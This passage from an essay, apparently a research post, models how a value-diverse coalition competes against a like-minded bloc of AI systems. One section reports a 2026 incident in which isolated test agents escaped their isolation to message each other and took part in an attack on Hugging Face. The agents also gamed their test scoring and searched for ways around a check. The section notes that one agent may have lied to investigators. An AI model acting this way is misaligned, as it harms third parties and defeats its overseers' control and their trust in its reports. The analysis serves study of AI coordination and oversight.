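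A loss also hurts the coalition more if the lost resources go to the bloc. In the discussion of his post, Christiano says he worries about people handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Suppose the coalition and the bloc start with equal resources. If the coalition wastes 1% of its resources every year, it has about 38% of the total after 50 years. If that 1% goes to the bloc instead, it has about 30%.

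In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards, because it may not be true by default. Coalitions also need to work on these remedies in advance, because if they design their lottery or voting rules after the contest has started, their strongest members may already know which rules would favour them.

### How AI changes the costs

AI could make promises between coalition members easier to trust. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, suggests that an AI might deploy subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Two parties could then each promise to cooperate only if the other had made the same promise. This would help a coalition more than a bloc, whose members have less reason to doubt one another.

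The same ability could also make bargaining more dangerous, because two members could lock in demands that can't both be met. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (stefan.torges, 2021) argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each system were aligned. Holdouts and threats could therefore still harm the coalition, however loyal each member's AI was.

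An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can quickly organise themselves without permission. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

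More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and in about five days the group sent over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 60 per agent. One agent became a coordinator after noticing "too many duplicate efforts". It gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents also adopted signals for stopping or vetoing work and for showing who was responsible for it. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. The group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

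The agents did useful work that a selfish member would have left to someone else, as one would expect in a group with low coordination costs, but they didn't always do it readily. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one agent tried to delay before others apparently persuaded it to run an experiment that would make it fail.

The agents also seem to have made a large shared mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the answers that would pass their tests. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they spent much of the following days looking for ways around that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented it. The agents got this belief from a paper about the test, so they may have made the mistake more because they shared a source than because they thought alike.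 People with different goals who read the same paper might have made the same mistake.

The incident is weak evidence about the effect of shared values. The agents ran on several models, and each had its own task. Those with impossible tasks shared the immediate aim of getting a passing score, but nobody knows whether they had the same final goal. A value-diverse coalition could also share an immediate aim. There was no comparison group whose members had different values, so we can't tell how much slower such a group would have been.

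The investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. They had so much data that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. One of these agents was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. The investigators didn't notice it lying about its findings, but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. A coalition that used AI to check whether its members were keeping their promises would have the same difficulty, especially if the members and the inspectors all used the same model.

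### Conditions that favour each side

A fast contest generally favours the bloc, because the same delay leaves the coalition further behind. Suppose everyone's resources grow by 10% a year, and the coalition needs six months longer than the bloc to agree on a plan. The coalition starts about 5% behind, and with a growth advantage of 1.8 percentage points a year it catches up in just under three years. If resources double every year, the same delay leaves it 29% behind, and catching up takes about 19 years.

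Higher volatility helps the coalition, and a fast contest might also be volatile. Doubling the volatility quadruples the growth gain, while the cost of meetings and inspections needn't rise. At 60% volatility, the formula gives the coalition an advantage of 7.2 points a year, which would cut those 19 years to about five. Quick changes could also make old routines obsolete, which is when Kets and Sandroni's mixed teams do best. The coalition does worst in a fast contest with predictable returns.

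Ruggedness matters because a varied group has little to add when every path leads to the same good solution. On the most rugged rings in the problem-solving simulations, random teams found solutions worth about 2.5% more than the best agents' solutions. If coordination had used up more than about 2.5% of the value of the random teams' solutions, the best agents would have done better.

The bloc's advantage in joint action increases as the coalition grows. If a plan needs every member's consent, and each of ten members independently agrees 95% of the time, the plan goes ahead 60% of the time. With thirty members, it goes ahead only 21% of the time. But a search succeeds if any one member succeeds, so the coalition can let members explore separately and seek agreement only on tasks that can't be divided.

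If one mistake can be fatal, a coalition that is less exposed to shared mistakes can tolerate much higher coordination costs. Suppose the two sides start out equal, and coordination slows the coalition's growth by one percentage point a year. After 50 years, the coalition has 38% of the total if the bloc survives. But if the bloc has a 0.44% chance each year of destroying itself through a blind spot that all its copies share, and the coalition has no such risk, the coalition's expected share is 50%. Above that level of risk, the coalition does better on average. This holds only if the mistake destroys the bloc alone. If it would destroy everyone, the coalition gains nothing from the bloc's failure, and its own members' separate experiments add more chances of disaster.
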